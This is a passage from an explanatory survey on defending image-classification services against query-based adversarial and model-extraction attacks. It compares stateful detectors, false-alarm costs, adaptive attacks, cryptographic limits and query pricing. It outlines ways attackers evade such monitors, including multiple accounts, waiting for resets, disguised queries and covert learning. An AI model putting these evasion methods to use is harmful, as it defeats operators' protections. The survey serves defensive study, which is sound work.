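Li and colleagues compared both detectors on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Queries before first alarm, Chen and colleagues | Queries before first alarm, Blacklight | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight |
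|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| NES, labels only | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% |
| HopSkipJump, labels only | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% |

Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 82% to 100% of the time against the older detector but never against Blacklight. The older detector clears its history after every alarm, so it can flag at most about one query in 51 (2%). Its low scores in the table are therefore mostly due to the assumption that a ban stops the attacker, not to a failure to recognise similar images.

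Across four datasets, Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 48 queries. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An operator would clear the stored fingerprints regularly, perhaps once a day, and an attacker could wait for each reset. In a simulation of this strategy, the fastest attack took about three years per image.

Hiding scores may make monitoring more effective. Chen and colleagues tested only services that return labels, and suspected that an attacker with scores would be harder to detect. Label-only attacks usually need more queries per image, which gives a detector more queries to examine. Blacklight's own tests don't show this advantage, because it detected NES after two queries whether or not the attack had scores.

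### Attacks that send few similar queries

A good proxy lets an attacker skip most of the search for an adversarial image. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the victim's exact gradient. One version needed about three queries per image, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time. If an attacker submits only the finished image, the detector has no related queries to compare it with.

Both groups rely on ensemble adversarial training, the defence described in the previous section, for this case. Chen and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Single-step adversarial examples from an independent proxy fooled the ordinary classifier 73.8% of the time and the defended one 14.4% of the time. The attack did not raise the defended classifier's error rate, which was already 14.6% on unaltered images, compared with 7.8% for the ordinary classifier.

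They also ran one of the few tests in which a proxy learned from the labels of a monitored victim. The attacker trained a small proxy on labels for 8,192 widely spaced variations of one image. The attack succeeded only 14% of the time, but set off 82 alarms per success, fewer than any other attack they tried. It succeeded 5% of the time against the classifier with ensemble adversarial training. Because the proxy was trained only on variations of a single image, the test provides little evidence about a proxy trained on thousands of different photographs.

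### What a small false-alarm rate means

Suppose a service receives 10 million honest queries a day. One attacker sends another 1,000, and the detector flags 98% of the attacker's queries. The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate, assuming that false alarms on honest queries are independent.

| False alarms per honest query | False alarms per day | Share of alarms caused by the attacker | Chance of a false alarm in a day for a customer who sends 1,000 queries |
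|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | 74,000 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8.9% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 49% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 91% | 1.0% |

Chen and colleagues used a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Blacklight's rate is 0.74% at a stricter setting that catches more attacks with large changes. At 0.1%, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and a service that banned accounts after one alarm would ban most of its busy customers within a day. To keep the chance of wrongly banning a customer who sends 1,000 queries a day below 1% over a year, the rate would have to be about one in 36 million.

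Refusing a single query does much less harm. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer loses one answer in a thousand and can try a different photograph. Juuti and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by returning the second or third most likely class instead, so that the attacker learns a false boundary. Honest customers who set off the alarm would then get wrong answers without knowing it.

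These rates come from tests in which the honest queries were mostly unrelated pictures. Real customers send frames from the same video, several shots of the same scene, or popular pictures that many others have already uploaded. Two copies of a picture have identical fingerprints, so Blacklight would flag the second. An operator could exempt exact copies, but resized copies and video frames are harder to distinguish from an attack. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher in practice than in these tests.

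Better tuning can't entirely remove the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity detectors and analyse how this trade-off affects an attack's progress.

### Attackers who adapt

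The inventors of these detectors also tested them against attackers who knew about the defence. With the most effective disguise that Chen and colleagues found, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms per success, compared with 6,377 without a disguise.

If the service stored each customer's last 10,000 queries, avoiding those alarms with a single account would raise the estimated cost of one adversarial example from $20 to about $1,500, at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries. But an attacker could accept the alarms and use 97 accounts, which is cheaper unless each account costs more than about $15. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open an account.

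The detectors did worse in tests by other researchers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) tested four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues, against a new family of adaptive attacks called OARS. These attacks did much better than the standard attacks and the earlier disguised ones. Several modified detectors also failed to stop them. Blacklight's record of stopping every attack therefore applies only to the attacks its inventors tried.

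In June 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* presented a detector in response. It uses the victim's scores as well as the similarity between images, which an operator can do even if customers see only labels. OARS still produced adversarial examples against this detector, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image, which the researchers think defeats the purpose of the attack.

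This is an improvement if the altered image has to look normal. It matters less against attackers like the phishers who cropped and blurred logos. The researchers also argue that any future attack would need similarly large changes, but other groups have yet to test this prediction.

### A limit from cryptography

If an attacker can copy a model using the labels of ordinary inputs, monitoring can't distinguish their queries from normal use. Monitoring can therefore prevent copying only if the attacker needs specially chosen queries, and *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that it can fail even in that case.

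Karchmer considers defences that examine the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence must let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who is extracting it. Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for models computable by decision trees whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs, provided that the problem of learning parity with noise is hard enough.

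In that problem, the task is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a random string and states whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first and third, 1011 is even and 1001 is odd. Ordinary algebra quickly finds the positions if every statement is true. If some are false, this method fails, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method works. Karchmer's theorem needs a strong form of this assumption, which nobody has proved.

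The method behind the theorem comes from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). The attacker combines each useful query with a noisy pattern from the parity problem, so that the result looks random to anyone without the attacker's secret. The attacker can use the secret to extract information from the answers as a whole. A monitor that could distinguish these queries from random ones would have solved the parity problem. The attack needs only labels, so hiding scores doesn't help.

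The proof covers decision trees with yes-or-no inputs and assumes that honest queries look like uniformly random strings. Karchmer proves a narrower result for some other input distributions, covering functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Image services meet neither condition. Random pixels look like static, so a monitor would detect such queries immediately.

The theorem therefore does not settle whether a detector could work for a photograph classifier. It does rule out a general guarantee, because a defence that provably protected every classifier would have to protect these trees too. The theorem covers only copying a model's labels, and finding adversarial examples can be easier than that.

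### Query limits, prices and proof-of-work

An operator who can't identify attackers can still make queries slower or more expensive for everyone. Query limits, which NIST and MITRE recommend, work best against attacks that need the most queries. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, an attacker could collect the 6,400 labels used against MetaMind in under four minutes.

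With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, those labels would take a week to collect, a boundary attack with 5,000 queries would take five days, and the 20 million labels of a data-free attack would take 55 years. But an attacker with seven accounts could collect the first set of labels in a day, and the limit would prevent a website that checks 10 million uploads a month from using the service.

Raising prices also mainly affects large customers. At $1.20 per thousand queries, that website pays $12,000 a month, and an attacker pays about $8 for 6,400 labels. A tenfold price increase would add about $69 to the attacker's total cost and $108,000 to the website's monthly bill. Higher prices deter attackers more than customers only when an attack needs more queries than a customer normally makes.

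*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account's queries reveal more about the model. The service estimates how much they reveal with a method called PATE, in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each query. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals. In the paper's tests, the defence increased the attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times and an ordinary user's by up to two times, without changing any answers.

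An attack may still be practical when each query takes a hundred times as long. If a query normally takes a tenth of a second, collecting 6,400 labels takes 11 minutes, or 18 hours with the hardest puzzles. For the website with 10 million uploads, just doubling the time per query would add 278 hours of computing a month. The hundredfold increase is a much greater obstacle to data-free attacks, because 20 million queries would take more than six years of computing instead of 23 days.

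The puzzles also depend on telling attackers from customers, so they have the same weaknesses as PRADA. An attacker who sends clear photographs of common objects from several accounts would get easy puzzles, while a hospital that sends rare and ambiguous scans could get hard ones.
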